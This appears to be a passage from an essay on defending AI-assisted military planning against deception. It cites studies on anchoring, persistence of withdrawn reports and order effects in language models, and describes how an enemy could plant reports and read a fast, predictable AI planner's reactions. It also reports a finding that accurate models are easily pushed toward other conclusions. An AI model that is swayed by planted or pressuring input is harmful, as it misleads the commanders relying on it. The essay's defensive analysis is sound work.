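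Review is most valuable where the model is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, 76 of which the model got wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17 points on the questions it got right, but by only five points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Advice may also discourage useful doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong.

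Military training may help people resist wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, see advice from an AI or a human analyst, and then keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18% for the public, after adjustment for background.

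Those figures are encouraging, but the cadets could check the advice by looking at the aircraft again, which a staff officer can't do with a forecast of the enemy's plans. The timing of the advice probably mattered too. The people solving puzzles could consult the assistant first, whereas everyone in the aircraft experiment had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. A human team should likewise write down its own estimate before it opens the planner's.

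### A reserve with a rule for releasing it

The earlier steps will sometimes fail, so the plan should still work if the estimate is wrong. Troops held at a central position will arrive late wherever the attack comes, but they won't be stuck on the wrong coast. If a division loses a quarter of its value by arriving late and all of it by being on the wrong coast, holding it back is the better choice whenever the planner is less than 75% sure of the target. The table's estimate of 42% for Calais is well below that threshold, so it would justify a reserve. Some divisions should still go forward, because the first ones on a beach are worth more than later ones. When enemy aircraft are destroying bridges and railways, as they were in France in 1944, arriving late is much more damaging and the case for a central reserve is weaker.

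A deceiver can also target the reserve, as the Allies did in 1944 with the German troops waiting at Calais. A command should therefore decide in advance what will release its reserve, such as a certain number of enemy divisions ashore or ten days without a second landing. But a patient enemy could delay the second landing until day eleven. Varying the date and the share of troops released makes that harder to plan.

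### Correcting the estimate later

An AI planner can redo an estimate within minutes and, unlike Garbo's controller in Madrid, has no reputation to protect. Both should make it easier for the planner to correct a mistake, but experiments show that it can still carry an early one through a long exchange.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that 15 models scored on average 39% lower when users revealed a task bit by bit than when they gave it all at once. The models made assumptions early, relied on them too much, and did not recover from a wrong turn. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models that searched for evidence themselves, and changed only the order of the documents on the first results page. This shifted how often nine of them adopted an answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in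 full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two set-ups differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The planner's own earlier reasoning seems to be a large part of the problem. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a short note giving the right answer corrected 80% of a model's wrong answers when the model saw no record of its earlier work, but only 23% when it saw a record that included its own reasoning. This agrees with the experiment in which Kumaran and colleagues hid a model's first answer from it.

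Reports can also continue to influence an AI planner after they are withdrawn. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave models a statement followed by an explicit correction. In eight of nine models, the old value still influenced later predictions and was roughly two to ten times as likely, relative to the correct value, as in a control text. A staff that discovers a double agent should therefore delete his reports and any summaries based on them from the planner's file, because adding a note that he was lying may not be enough.

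Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), all the models overreacted to new data and showed no sign of holding on to earlier beliefs. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models and found that the most accurate were often also the easiest to push towards a different conclusion. A planner built on such a model would drop a false story quickly, but it might drop a true estimate just as quickly if the commander disliked it or the enemy planted one more report.

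Starting afresh has the same drawback. In the experiment with correcting notes, a wrong note overturned 28% of the model's right answers on questions where it was easily swayed. Nearly all of that effect disappeared when the model could see its own correct reasoning. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested two small models by asking the question again without the earlier conversation. This removed the falsehoods that had persisted in 2 of 200 cases. But right answers after genuine corrections also fell, from 163 in 200 to none, because the new session no longer contained the evidence for those corrections.

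On this evidence, the best procedure is to open a new session at fixed intervals and give it every report the staff has not withdrawn, all at once and without the previous estimate. Officers then compare the new estimate with the old one. This takes little computing, but somebody has to keep an accurate list of withdrawn reports.

### What reactions tell the deceiver

The deceiver also adjusts over time, if he can see whether the enemy believes him. In 1944 the Allies could tell from German messages. The enemy's visible reaction can also show it. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a false radio call that Maurin made in January 2025 from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. His side did not know who held a trench at the village of Kotlyne. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later a drone's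 thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person and starting to search the trench. This reaction revealed that Russian soldiers held the position, apparently with a prisoner, and that the Russians acted on what they overheard.

Those were human reactions, and Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, says he has proposed effects on automated systems but not observed them. But a planner that reacts quickly and in the same way each time should be easier to read. For example, a human staff might move troops on the day of a false report 60% of the time if it believes the report, and 20% of the time for unrelated reasons. A deceiver who was 50% sure that his story worked would be 75% sure after seeing a move, because the likelihood ratio is three. An AI planner might send a drone within ten minutes 90% of the time when it believes the report, while a drone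 would appear by coincidence 5% of the time. The ratio is then 18, and seeing the drone would make him 95% sure. Because the reaction comes within minutes, he could also try several more stories that day.

Requiring an officer to approve each move slows an enemy who is trying to learn which reports cause the planner to act. The command can make this harder still by issuing its orders together once a day, so that the enemy can't tell which of twenty reports caused a move. This delays orders by up to a day, which is too long for air defence but tolerable for moving an army's reserves. A command that has recognised a deception can also pretend to believe it and let the deceiver make further plans on the mistaken assumption that it worked.

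### The cost of constant suspicion

All these procedures make a staff more suspicious, but most warnings are true. Suppose five in every 100 warnings are staged, and a planner rejects 80% of the staged ones and 20% of the true ones. It then rejects four staged warnings and 19 true ones. That is worthwhile only if acting on a staged warning does nearly five times as much harm as ignoring a true one. Telling the planner to assume the opposite of each report would be no safer against an enemy who knows it does this.

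People already tend to reject AI advice in some settings. Kahn and colleagues found that when the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer, the cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and followed wrong advice in 4%. The public rejected correct advice just as often. Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

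In the example with 100 warnings, the planner could mark the 23 doubtful ones for checking instead of rejecting them. If each check takes one reconnaissance flight, the command uses 23 flights to catch four deceptions without automatically discarding 19 true warnings. A warning of an attack within the hour leaves no time for a flight, so the staff needs a standing order for such cases. The order could be, for example, to alert the troops on the threatened coast but leave the reserves where they are.
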